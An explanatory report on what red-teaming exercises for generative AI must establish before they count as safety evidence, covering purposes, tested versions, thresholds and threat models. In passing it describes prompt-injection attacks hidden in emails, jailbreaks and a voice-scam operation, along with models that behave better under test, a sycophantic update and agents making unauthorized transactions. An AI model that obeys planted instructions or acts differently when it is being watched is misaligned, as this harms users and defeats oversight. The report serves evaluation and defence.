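# Questions a red-teaming exercise for generative AI should answer before it is cited as evidence of safety

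## What is red teaming, and how does it become evidence of safety?

Red teaming is a structured effort to find flaws in a system by acting as an adversary, or sometimes a careless user, would. In generative AI (software that produces text, images, sound or computer code on request), this usually means that people or other programs try to make the software do things its developer does not want, such as helping with a crime, leaking private data or telling a sick person to stop taking medicine. Developers report the results in a system card, a document describing a released model's testing and safeguards. The results then appear in news stories and government policy, often as a reason to think the product is safe.

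The term "red teaming" comes from war games. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025), the Prussian army adopted a tabletop simulation in 1812 that used blue pieces for its own side and red for the enemy, and Cold War analysts at the RAND Corporation kept red for the Soviet Union. The US National Security Agency applied the idea to computer security in the 1980s, with teams that played the attacker against classified systems.

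OpenAI has used outside red teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025). In October 2023 a US executive order defined red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ..." and directed federal agencies to write guidelines for it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but people still use the definition.

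Suppose a company sells an assistant that summarizes a customer's email. The model is the trained network that reads the email and writes the summary. The system is everything the customer uses: the model, the company's standing instructions, the input and output filters, the mailbox access and the interface. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop harmful output or action, such as training the model to refuse to write scam letters, filtering out suspicious links or closing an abuser's account. A jailbreak is an input that gets the system to do what its safeguards should prevent, such as a cover story that gets the assistant to write a scam letter.

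The difference between model and system matters because some flaws appear only when the whole system is tested. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) use a similar hypothetical email assistant to explain how their red team at Microsoft maps out an attack. A scammer sends the customer an email containing hidden instructions. The assistant follows them and gives the customer an innocent-looking summary that contains a malicious link. Testing the model alone in a chat window would not reveal this flaw, because the attack depends on the assistant reading the customer's email. Majumdar and colleagues think most AI red teaming still looks for faults in models and neglects the products, users and institutions around them.

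### Benchmarks, penetration tests and audits

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed way of scoring the answers. AdvBench, a widely used one, has 520 prompts. Since every model is tested on the same items, anyone can compare the scores, which red teaming does not allow them to do well. But the items cover only harms that somebody had already thought of. A red team can adapt to the system it is testing, follow a hunch, and find a new kind of harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat the two as complementary, with red teams finding new problems and benchmark builders turning them into standard items.

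Penetration testing is narrower than red teaming. The *penetration testing* glossary entry from NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as testing in which assessors try to circumvent or defeat a system's security features, typically under set constraints. A penetration tester would try to break into the email assistant's server. A red teamer might do that too, but might also check what the assistant writes to a customer in despair, which doesn't involve defeating a security feature.

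An audit is a formal review of whether a system, or the organization behind it, meets stated standards and policies. An auditor checks every item on a list, while a red team looks where it expects to find problems and doesn't have to cover everything. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) cites an old warning from the security researchers Wood and Duggan that people who mistake red teaming for an audit may share less about their weak points.

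*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova et al., 2026) observes that automated attack tools blur the line between red teaming and benchmarking. "We red-teamed the model extensively" can therefore mean that specialists worked for six months or that a script ran a list of prompts overnight.

### Finding a flaw and failing to find one

If testers get the email assistant to leak a customer's mail and can reproduce the leak, they have shown that the assistant can leak mail, however many other sessions produce no leak. But Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that after one harmful output, a tester still may not know how often the same prompt would work, why it worked, or what other approaches would work. With offensive or upsetting content, people may even disagree about whether the output was harmful.

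If the testers find nothing, either the flaw is absent or very rare, or they missed it. The more likely they were to find the flaw if it existed, the more strongly their result suggests that it is absent or very rare. If their tests could not have detected it, finding nothing is no evidence that the flaw is absent.

Testers can measure how often their procedure catches a flaw by using it to attack a positive control, which is a system known to have that flaw. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the catch rate, and that nobody can weigh a clean result without it. According to the paper, a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure when a harm is common enough that a test of decent size should encounter it, but it is very weak evidence about rare catastrophes.

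In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that failing to identify risks does not imply that those risks are low. They add that bugs frequently evade detection, particularly when red teams have little access or few resources. For "frequently" they cite one 2023 study of tools for finding flaws in neural networks, which is weak evidence of how often red teams miss things in general. The main point hardly needs a statistic, because any search can miss something. They also note that the makeup of the team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the available tools can all change the outcome significantly, so two competent teams could test the same system and get different results.

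### From "testers tried" to "safe in use"

A meaningful safety claim states that a named system keeps a named risk below a stated level in stated conditions of use. A red-teaming exercise shows only what happened when certain testers tried certain things, so getting from those results to the claim takes an argument. A developer's written argument, together with its evidence, is called a safety case. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes red teaming among the methods that can supply evidence for a safety case. One drawback it lists is that red teams sometimes fail to find vulnerabilities.

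The argument often goes unwritten. Suppose the company behind the email assistant announces that ten testers spent two weeks trying to make it leak customers' mail and failed, and that the assistant is therefore safe to use. That conclusion follows only if all of the following are true.

1. The testers went after the harm in question. With instructions to look for "harmful behavior" of any kind, they may have spent most of the fortnight collecting rude replies, which come more easily than leaks.

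2. They would have succeeded if a real attacker could. This fails if the real attackers have more skill, money or patience than the testers had. It also fails if the model behaves better under test than in use, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish the two settings.

3. Whoever judged the attempts would have recognized a success. The judge is often another language model. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that this works well for simple matters such as spotting hate speech, and less reliably in fields like medicine and cybersecurity, where they turned to human specialists.

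4. The things they tried can stand for the things they did not. Kaur breaks this into three conditions: enough trials to tell a real difference from luck, test inputs that resemble the inputs in real use, and good behavior that extends beyond the exact wordings tested. The last is no formality. Researchers have got past a model's safety training merely by rephrasing a request that it would otherwise refuse.

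5. The testers had the same system that customers get. A newer model, a changed instruction or a freshly connected calendar can each open a route that did not exist during the test. So can ordinary software. In one Microsoft operation the weak point of an AI video service was an outdated video-processing component, and the model had nothing to do with it.

6. The company repaired whatever lesser flaws did turn up, and the repairs worked without causing new trouble.

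7. Use stays roughly as the testers imagined it. Customers find new purposes for a product and attackers learn. Systems also begin to deal with other AI systems, a situation in which red teaming is especially difficult, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

Even if each of these steps is likely to hold, the chance that all seven hold can be much lower. To illustrate, suppose generously that each step has a 90% chance of holding if the steps before it hold. The chance that all seven hold is then 0.9^7, or about 48%. If any step fails, the two weeks of testing can no longer be used to judge whether the assistant is dangerous.

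Red teaming can also overstate danger when the harm depends on what a person does with an answer, as with advice on weapons. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticizes exercises for ending as soon as harmful content appears, which leaves open whether anyone could use that content. Red-team reports also rarely compare what a motivated person could do with the system to what they could do with an ordinary web search. This difference is called uplift. Unless it is measured, readers can't tell whether a successful attack reveals a serious danger or only produces information that was already available.

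### Where the checklist idea comes from

The idea of using a standard list of questions to assess these exercises owes much to Feffer and colleagues, five Carnegie Mellon University researchers who presented their study at the AI, Ethics, and Society conference in October 2024. They wanted to know whether people meant the same activity when they said "red teaming."

They gathered six exercises from public reports and news stories: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on its language model Gopher, Anthropic's on an early Claude and on Claude 2, and a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON, where attendees attacked various models. They then searched the research literature and sorted 104 papers by type of risk and method of attack. As a check, they read the public comments that companies, academics, campaigners and private citizens had sent to NIST, and found requests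 for a clearer definition of red teaming in many of them.

Red teaming varied in almost every respect that would matter to someone relying on it. Its purpose was often vague, and some early work called red teaming was closer to open-ended exploration of what a model could do. Some testers had the model with its guardrails and some without. In one exercise, crowdworkers had under an hour for a task; in another, handpicked experts had months; in a third, language models attacked language models. There was also no common pattern in the decisions that followed about what to fix and what to tell the public.

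Their answer was a question bank in three phases. Before the exercise, the organizers should be able to state which version of the model they will test and with which guardrails, their threat model (who might cause which harm, and how), which vulnerability they are looking for and why, what level of risk they would accept, who is on the team, and what would count as success. The questions for the exercise itself cover the testers' instructions, access and methods, as well as their time and computing power and whether these resemble a real adversary's. The questions for afterwards cover the reports and who may read them, the cost of the exercise, the measures against whatever the testers found, and who is responsible for carrying those measures out. One of these last questions is how successful the exercise was by the criteria set beforehand. An organization that wrote down no criteria cannot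 answer it and can call any outcome a success.

People remember the study for the phrase "security theater", meaning measures that make an audience feel protected without protecting it much. Feffer and colleagues applied the phrase to the habit of offering red teaming, which public documents define loosely, as the answer to every worry about safety. They allowed that companies may do effective work in private, and they found that in all six cases red teaming had exposed harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to miss. But each exercise covered a limited set of vulnerabilities, and accounts of the repairs were often vague. Under those conditions, they argued, red teaming could become an "approval-stamping process" in which the fact that somebody did some red teaming serves as the assurance.

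The paper presents its question bank as a hoped-for "start of a broader conversation", not as finalized guidelines, and leaves testing and refining it to later work. It also acknowledges limits in its evidence. It could draw only on what companies had chosen to disclose, and six cases picked from public reports cannot represent a whole industry, especially now that the newest of them dates from 2023. The bank also lacks a question about how often the testers' procedure catches a flaw known to be present. Without that figure, a reader who has every other answer still cannot tell how strongly a clean result supports a claim of safety.

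## What was the exercise for, and which decision did it inform?

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* gives four goals of red teaming: discovering new risks, stress-testing safeguards, adding expertise that a company's staff may lack in fields such as chemistry, and getting an independent assessment when the public doesn't trust the company to evaluate its own model. A developer may report exercises with all four goals in the same paragraph of a system card, but they support quite different conclusions.

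### Four purposes under one name

Testers talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can hold a spoken conversation, found that it sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice. This kind of discovery yields examples but no rate, because testers who follow their hunches do not take a fair sample of conversations. Three reports of an imitated voice might come from thirty sessions or three thousand.

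A stress test examines an existing safeguard. Testers of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E got sexually explicit pictures past its defenses by describing innocent things that look like the forbidden ones, and OpenAI strengthened the defenses before release. If OpenAI had also stated how well the defenses needed to hold, and against whom, another round of testing could have supported a claim that they met that standard. That claim would cover only one safeguard and one kind of picture. It would not show whether DALL-E could fake a news photograph. Its strength would also depend on how strong the attacks were. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), a test with weaker attacks than a real expert would use may support only a narrower claim about resistance to simple prompting.

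Domain experts can judge whether a model's advice is correct and how much it would help someone. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how specialists tried their own biological scenarios on a version of the model that answers every request. They scored how much its guidance would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. These scores are informed opinions about how dangerous the advice is. No novices took part, so the scores don't measure what novices would achieve. They also aren't evidence about refusals, because this version never refused.

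OpenAI no longer calls this kind of expert probing "red teaming" and now uses the term only for stress tests of specific safeguards. Its earlier white paper applied the term to scientists' work on the o1 models, including their help with biological experiments. The company's older and newer system cards may therefore use different names for much the same activity.

Independent assessment concerns who does the testing, so a company can combine it with any of the other goals. Outsiders have less reason to overlook problems, which gives readers more reason to believe their findings. But independence doesn't make up for limited time or access, such as two days with only a chat window.

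Confusing the purposes can lead readers to misinterpret a result. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 requests for help with hacking. The refusals are successes if the exercise tests safeguards, but missing data if it tests the model's capabilities, since the tester then has only 60 answers to assess. OpenAI therefore recommends that outside evaluators state which kind of claim they are testing: how capable a system is, how well its safeguards hold, or how it compares with other systems.

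### Choosing the criterion before seeing the result

France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security advises evaluators who are short of time or money to start by establishing what decision the work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, summarizes this advice in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Readers can apply the same test to any announcement about red teaming. If the company would have released the product whatever the testers found, the exercise may have improved the filters, but it did not inform the decision to release.

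To inform that decision, someone has to settle two questions from Feffer and colleagues' question bank before testing starts: what counts as a successful attack, and how much risk is acceptable. In 2023 the UK government described good practice as setting risk thresholds in advance and being prepared to pause if the measures promised for a threshold were not in place. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of government institutes in nine countries and the European Union, says that a precise definition of what a test measures, written beforehand, limits what anyone can claim from the results. The guidance does not cover red teaming, but the same reasoning applies. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* says that evaluators should state the purpose in their report so that readers can check the claim against it.

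People who already know the result can pick a criterion that it meets, often without any dishonesty. Suppose the makers of a poor filter test it on five independent measures, each with a 20% chance of looking good by luck. The chance that at least one looks good is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%, so if they choose the measure afterwards, they can report a good result about two-thirds of the time. If they had committed to one measure beforehand, the chance would have been 20%. They can also choose the threshold afterwards, so that "below 5%" seems a reasonable standard when 3% of attacks succeed, and "below 10%" does when 8% succeed.

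Capability tests offer a partial parallel. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, committed in advance to a private set of test items. According to the *2026 May "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), a DeepSeek model was competitive on the benchmarks DeepSeek had reported but did less well on CAISI's set. This doesn't prove that DeepSeek picked flattering tests, because a model can also do better on public items it has seen in training.

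Setting the threshold early is not enough if the company chooses one its product already passes. OpenAI's white paper concludes that red teaming needs "externally specified thresholds", but outsiders have little guidance on how to specify them. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI governance research center GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards are effective. It also recommends that developers specify how the requirements will tighten as models give more help with biological misuse, so a threshold that was right for one model may be too lax for the next.

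### Five steps for evaluating a safeguard

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out a process for developers who want to show that their safeguards prevent misuse.

1. State the requirement. The developer writes down what the safeguards must achieve, preferably with the attackers it has in mind and any assumptions it is making. It can take the requirement from its usage policy or from its safety framework, a document on how it will manage catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the frameworks of twelve companies and observed that new laws increasingly use them to hold companies to account.

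2. Describe the safeguards. Some stop a user from getting harmful output, some keep attackers from using the system at all, and some keep the other safeguards working as new attacks appear.

3. Gather evidence that they are sufficient. The developer can red-team all the safeguards together or one at a time, run a fixed set of test prompts, or attack the system with other AI tools. AISI thinks it important that third parties either collect some of this evidence or assess it.

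4. Plan regular reassessment, since a safeguard that holds at release may fail later.

5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. The developer writes a justification, shows it to outsiders who can criticize it, and perhaps publishes a redacted version.

Red teaming is one of several sources of evidence in the third step. A company that announces only that it red-teamed its safeguards has left out the first and last steps.

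AISI illustrates the first step by turning a rule that users may not carry out cyberattacks with the model into a requirement that the safeguards must prevent them from doing so. This usefully moves responsibility from the user to the developer. But if the requirement is taken literally, a single success by anyone would violate it, and it is hard to see how a widely used system could pass. To be testable, the requirement needs to specify a particular attacker and a numerical threshold.

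### From "users may not" to a threshold

In this hypothetical example, the email assistant from the previous section has a usage policy that prohibits users from writing fraudulent email with it. The company has in mind a small-time scammer with an ordinary account and no programming skill who wants to send 200 emails, each tailored to its victim. All the figures here are invented.

Writing the letters by hand takes 15 minutes each, or 50 hours in all. With an unguarded assistant it takes a minute each, or a little over 3 hours. The assistant would therefore save the scammer about 47 hours, and if evading the safeguards takes longer than that, the scammer is better off without it. The company can now write a requirement with a decision attached:

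*The safeguards must cost a scammer of this kind at least 47 hours of evasion for 200 usable letters. If any of our ten testers, who are at least as skilled, needs less time, we will not release the letter-writing feature.*

Suppose one tester gets the letters after spending 30 hours evading the safeguards. Without the requirement, the company could truthfully announce that a skilled attacker needed 30 hours to defeat them, which sounds impressive. Under the requirement, the safeguards have failed because the scammer still saves about 17 hours, so the company holds the feature back.

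The answer depends a lot on what the scammer would do otherwise. If a free program elsewhere can write each letter in two minutes, the assistant saves only one minute per letter. The threshold then drops to a little over 3 hours, and the same 30 hours passes easily. A company could make a case for either comparison, so it should have to choose one before it knows which would give it a pass.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to a hypothetical developer worried about large-scale harm. The attacker is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks on the attempt. The red team measures how long it takes to get harmful requests past the safeguards, and the developer adds that time to the novice's work. If ten days with an unguarded assistant would give the novice a given chance of success, and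 evading the safeguards takes another twenty, the novice now needs thirty days for the same chance, and many would give up before then.

The developer then estimates the yearly risk by multiplying the number of attempts, the damage from each success and the average chance of success, allowing for how long attackers are willing to keep going. It does this with and without the guarded assistant and takes the difference. With 20 attempts a year, $50 million of damage per success, and a chance of success that rises from 1% to 1.5%, the assistant adds 20 × $50 million × 0.005, or $5 million of expected damage a year. The developer may release the assistant if the threshold is $10 million, but not if it is $2 million. It also keeps testing after release and gives itself one month to correct a deployment if the estimated risk is heading past the threshold.

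Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and many of the inputs are expert guesses. They also say that this kind of argument is hard to make when an attacker can do great harm with only a few requests. Even so, the calculation lets a critic object that 20 attempts is too few, which a statement that testing was "extensive" would not. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* similarly argues that thresholds let a developer decide on release in a way that others can follow.

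### Leaving some exercises open-ended

A requirement to test for one harm draws testers' attention away from others. In *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, a talk about evaluation work at RAND, the speaker acknowledges that tests tied to policymakers' existing priorities may not target the most concerning capabilities. Organizers also often don't know what to test. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, which draws on 17 pilot projects that tested AI applications, concludes that running tests was the easy part, while choosing them and interpreting the results was hard.

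OpenAI often gives exploratory testers open-ended instructions for this reason. Testers of GPT-4 discovered that it could encode and decode text in formats that people can't easily read, which led OpenAI to study whether one model could encrypt a message for another to decrypt. Testers told to collect, say, violent or hateful answers would have had little reason to try encoding text.

Narrow tests can miss harmful behavior, as an April 2025 update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT showed. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the standard evaluations had generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty. Some of OpenAI's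 expert testers, who had spent time talking to the model, said that it felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and began withdrawing it three days later.

These were informal spot checks rather than red teaming, but the lesson applies to both. Open-ended testing found a sign of trouble, and OpenAI had no rule for what to do when testers were uneasy but the metrics looked good. It has since committed to blocking launches on such signals even when the metrics are good.

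An open-ended exercise can be a good reason to delay a release, but it is a poor reason to tell the public that a product is safe, because nobody defined the harm, the attacker or the result that would have counted as failure. To get both benefits, a company can explore first, turn what it finds into requirements, and then run a separate test against them. OpenAI did part of this with the imitated voices. It used the testers' examples to build safeguards and an evaluation that detects when GPT-4o departs from its preset voice. Unlike the original discovery, the results of that evaluation could support a safety claim about voice imitation if they were compared with a stated limit.

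## Which version of the system was tested?

Even a threshold fixed in advance applies only to the system the testers had in front of them. Suppose they attacked the email assistant in March, without its link filter, and customers get it in May with the filter and access to a calendar. The company then needs a reason to think the March result still holds. To judge that reason, readers need to know seven things about the tested system:

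- The model version, including any fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). The product's name doesn't settle this. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones OpenAI first released.
- The standing instructions. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company reports that the safety instructions on its chat site improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A business that builds its own product on the model writes its own instructions and can't count on the same improvement.
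- The filters, monitors and account rules around the model.
- The tools and data it can reach, such as a mailbox, a web browser or a means of payment.
- The interface. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a model that accepts both text and pictures. It usually refused illegal requests typed as text, but often complied when the request arrived inside an image. Testers who only typed would have missed this.
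- The stage of development, since a model changes a good deal in its last weeks of training.
- The date, because companies keep changing products after release, often under the same name.

### OpenAI's four kinds of test version

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* distinguishes four kinds of version that a company can give its testers.

| Version tested | What the results show about the product people use | What they leave open |
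|---|---|---|
| Before release, without safeguards | Some of what the model could do if every safeguard failed | How often users would get harmful help |
| Before release, with some safeguards | How well the model refuses without help from filters | What the filters would stop |
| Before release, with model and system safeguards | How well most of the defenses work together | The effect of account bans and of any later changes |
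| Released product | What users could get from it at the time of the test | Whether anyone had already come to harm |

"Without safeguards" can describe two different models. One hasn't yet had post-training, the stage that turns a predictor of text into a usable assistant. It is awkward to work with and may fail at things the finished model can do, so its failure to help with a weapon is not very reassuring. The other, which Anthropic calls a "helpful-only" version, is an assistant without any safeguards, and it is a much better guide to the model's abilities.

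OpenAI's published jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra belong in the table's second row because OpenAI attacked the model directly, without the filters it uses in production. On a fixed set of jailbreaks about hacking, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Because OpenAI chose prompts designed to defeat its earlier models, and ChatGPT has further defenses, the remaining 8.5% is not the share of attacks that would work on ChatGPT.

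Readers can't calculate how often attacks on the product succeed by combining separate tests of its parts. Suppose 10 of 100 attacks get harmful answers from the model alone, and the filter catches 90% of harmful answers in its own test. If the model and the filter fail independently, about 1 attack in 100 succeeds. But if disguising a request gets it past both, all 10 may succeed. OpenAI trains its model to refuse harmful biological requests and trains its filters separately, to make shared failures less likely. Testers have to attack the model and filters together to find out whether that worked.

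Testers can examine a version with model and system safeguards before release. That version may lack account bans, which can make the product look weaker than it is. The scammer from the previous section needs 200 letters, but a real account might be banned by the tenth. The released product has all the defenses, but users already have access to it by the time testers do.

### What the model can do and what users can get

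If a company tests only the finished product, it may not be able to tell whether the model couldn't answer a question or refused to. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical knowledge involved in making biological weapons, and used the experts' consensus score of 80% as its warning level. Astra scored 63%, but it had declined to answer many of the questions fully. When OpenAI counted those as correct, the score rose to 90%, so Astra's true ability could be on either side of the warning level. OpenAI took the cautious view, but testing a version that never refused would have given a more direct answer.

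Testing a model without its safeguards also shows how much safety depends on them. Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run a harmful influence campaign on its own. The helpful-only version fell well short of the ability required, and the fully trained model refused the tasks. So even if the refusals had failed, the model probably couldn't have run the campaign. The helpful-only version of the newer Mythos 5.1 scored within the range Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic calls this result inconclusive because the test seems to have become too easy and its targets were simulated people. Still, the result is more reason to check how well that model's refusals hold up.

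On their own, though, results from a stripped version can greatly exaggerate what an ordinary user can get. OpenAI tested whether Astra could write code proving that a software flaw could be exploited. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks under standard access and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a more permissive form of access for vetted security workers. The 2.4% describes what most customers can get, but the 92% also matters to the public because an attacker might take over a vetted account, a possibility OpenAI includes in its threat model.

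Companies also run less guarded versions of their systems internally, which tests of the finished product don't cover. In 2026 OpenAI had a security incident that involved Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and centered on difficult problems from a hacking benchmark. Based on retrospective testing, OpenAI believes its product safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, the public product could have passed a red-teaming exercise while a less guarded internal version was causing problems.

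### Flaws outside the model

Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the AI video service Microsoft tested used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video files. An attacker could upload a specially made file to make the service send requests to internal resources that outsiders aren't supposed to reach, and perhaps gain wider privileges. Retraining the model wouldn't have fixed this. The service's developers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network.

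In another operation, the model was one part of a longer attack. The red team got the system to reveal some of its internal functions, used planted instructions to make it write a script that called those functions, and then ran the script to extract users' private data. The first step might have seemed harmless in a test of the model alone.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite a flaw that other researchers found in GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot. An eavesdropper could reconstruct encrypted replies from the lengths of the small pieces of text in them. The weakness was in how the companies sent the replies, so a system would have had it even if its model refused every harmful request.

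### One model in three products

Suppose a company red-teams a chatbot that has no tools. The company then uses the same model in an agent that reads and sends email. It also publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can download and run it. The table shows what happens to four invented findings about the chatbot.

| Finding about the chatbot | Email agent | Downloadable weights |
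|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards, it writes convincing scam letters | Carries over, and the agent may also be able to send them | Carries over |
| It refuses 95 of 100 requests for such letters | Needs retesting, since the agent may act differently from how it talks | Holds only until somebody trains the refusals away |
| A filter removes suspicious links from its replies | Holds only if the filter also checks outgoing mail | Does not carry over, since the user can leave the filter out |
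| Testers could not make it leak a customer's mail | Does not carry over, since the chatbot had no mail to leak | Does not carry over if the user connects a mailbox |

The model's abilities carry over best from one version to another because they come with the weights, while its refusals are less dependable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that answers politely while using a tool to send private data out. That agent would pass a test for harmful text but fail one for harmful actions. If the weights are downloadable, the company also can't ban an abuser's account or recall the copies if someone later finds a flaw.

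In September 2026, OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra in "dots", agents that work continuously and can follow up by email, text message and Slack. It had already tested the model in Codex, its coding agent, and had to decide which of those results still applied. It repeated some of the tests in dots, and several results barely changed. For example, the safeguards blocked 87.5% of high-risk hacking activity in dots, compared with 85% in Codex.

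A dot may work through a long series of tasks for one person, and permission for one task doesn't always extend to the next. OpenAI wrote a new test for this problem. Dots overstepped in moderate ways, such as carrying information between unrelated tasks, in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. OpenAI saw no severe breaches. The repeated Codex tests were useful, but they couldn't have revealed how this problem grows with the number of tasks.

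### When a change makes an old result inapplicable

When a system changes after testing, a finding of no flaws is less likely to hold than a flaw testers can reproduce. The flaw remains until someone blocks the particular method they used, but the clean result holds only if every method of attack still fails, so any change that might let one succeed puts it in doubt.

Adding a tool often opens a new way to attack the system. If an email assistant gains access to a calendar, an attacker can hide instructions in a meeting invitation, and the assistant has new information to leak. Earlier results on whether it writes scam letters may still apply, but the old test for leaks doesn't cover the calendar. Removing a tool is usually less of a worry.

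New instructions can matter just as much. OpenAI tested its models on workplace tasks with and without a policy telling them when to ask the user for confirmation. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorized transactions was 38.0% without the policy and 7.4% with it. These tests were deliberately difficult, so the rates in ordinary use should be lower, but a developer who deleted the policy could still have lost most of the protection without changing the model. Astra's rate fell only from 6.8% to 4.3% with the policy, so an instruction's benefit on one model is a poor guide to its benefit on another.

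Further training can weaken a model's refusals even when the developer means no harm. A more capable model can also lose a protection that its predecessor had by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a small model may be immune to harmful instructions written in code because it can't read the code. If a company replaces it with a larger model that can, the earlier clean test result no longer applies.

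Some differences between versions' test results are noise. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the model snapshot, the scaffold (the software that runs the model) and the test run. A rise in successful attacks from 3% to 5% may therefore be noise. But if the company's limit is 4%, that noise can determine whether the product passes, so a company should be wary of a version that only just meets its limit.

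CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that the European Union's code of practice for advanced AI models calls for a risk assessment before release and before any significant update. The amount of the model that changed is a poor measure of significance, because connecting a system to a mailbox leaves the model unchanged but can matter more than weeks of extra training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that added tools, edited prompts and model updates can all make a system fail a test it once passed. It recommends turning every discovered attack into an automatic test that each new version must pass.

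### Reporting the differences

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards, so Anthropic states in its September 2026 system card which one it used for each evaluation. It generally used Mythos to measure the model's underlying abilities and Fable to represent what the public gets.

When a product changes between testing and release, the developer should list the changes and state which tests it repeated. If it didn't repeat a test, it should explain why the old result still applies or withdraw the claim. For the email assistant, two or three lines would do:

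*We tested the version of March 3, without the link filter or calendar access. In April we added both and updated the model. We repeated the scam-letter test on the released version but not the mail-leak test, so we make no claim about leaks.*

Testers sometimes don't know that they have the wrong version. In one of OpenAI's hacking tests, Astra broke into a widely used web browser after 29 hours. The supervising experts then discovered that their copy lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours. If they had stopped at the first success, the browser's makers could fairly have replied that nobody had broken into the version people use.

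## Which attackers and which harms did it represent?

Testers can have exactly the version that customers use and still represent only a few of the people who might cause harm with it. Readers need the threat model to find out whom a result covers. It has seven parts: the actor, the actor's aim, skill, money and time, access to the system, the route to harm, and the victim. The table lists them for three people who could cause harm through the email assistant.

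| | Scammer | Mail thief | Hurried customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Defraud strangers | Steal one customer's mail | Clear the inbox before lunch |
| Skill | Cannot program | Can hide instructions in an email | None needed |
| Money and time | A subscription and a few evenings | Little money, several days | A few minutes |
| Access | An ordinary account | No account, but can email the customer | An ordinary account linked to a mailbox |
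| Route to harm | Gets the assistant to write fraudulent letters | The assistant reads the email and obeys it | Trusts a summary that omits a doctor's warning |
| Victim | Whoever receives the letters | The customer | The customer |

An account ban might stop the scammer but not the thief, who has no account, and it would be a poor way to protect the hurried customer. A company that tests only for scammers therefore learns little about the other two.

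For attacks hidden in documents, the threat model has to state what the attacker can write to. *GPT-Red* (2026) does this for an AI model trained to attack other models. The attacking model may change one tool response, such as a single search result, or a few less important files, such as a downloaded market report. It may not change privileged files, such as the user's standing instructions to the agent. It gets a limited number of tries, and sometimes sees everything the target did afterwards. Most outside attackers would see much less, so the test is harsh in this respect. But it doesn't cover an attacker who has broken into the user's computer and can change the privileged files too.

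Red teams need separate tests for harm that no one intends. The Microsoft team described by Bullwinkel and colleagues plays ordinary users as well as attackers. In one operation, the team held long conversations with a chatbot while posing as people who were grieving or thinking of harming themselves. In another, it asked an image generator for scenes with "a secretary" and "a boss", made 50 images per prompt, and recorded the gender of each person by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when an attacker deliberately elicits it. They don't explain why, but there are far more ordinary users than attackers, and ordinary users aren't expecting harmful content.

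Some accidents are hard to foresee. A participant in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), a study of regular language model users, asked a model about sterilizing laboratory specimens. The model's answer was to use ethanol on the participant's frogs, which would have killed them. A tester looking for poison recipes would be unlikely to ask that question.

### Microsoft's scheme

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe each vulnerability under five headings. One of their operations, on automated scams, shows how the headings work:

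- **System:** the model or application under test. Here it was a language model connected to software that converts speech to text and back.
- **Actor:** the person the testers imitate, in this case a scammer.
- **Tactics, techniques and procedures:** the stages of the attack, the methods used at each stage, and the steps needed to repeat it. The testers used a jailbreak to get the model to accept the scam, supplied it with persuasion tactics, and gave it a voice.
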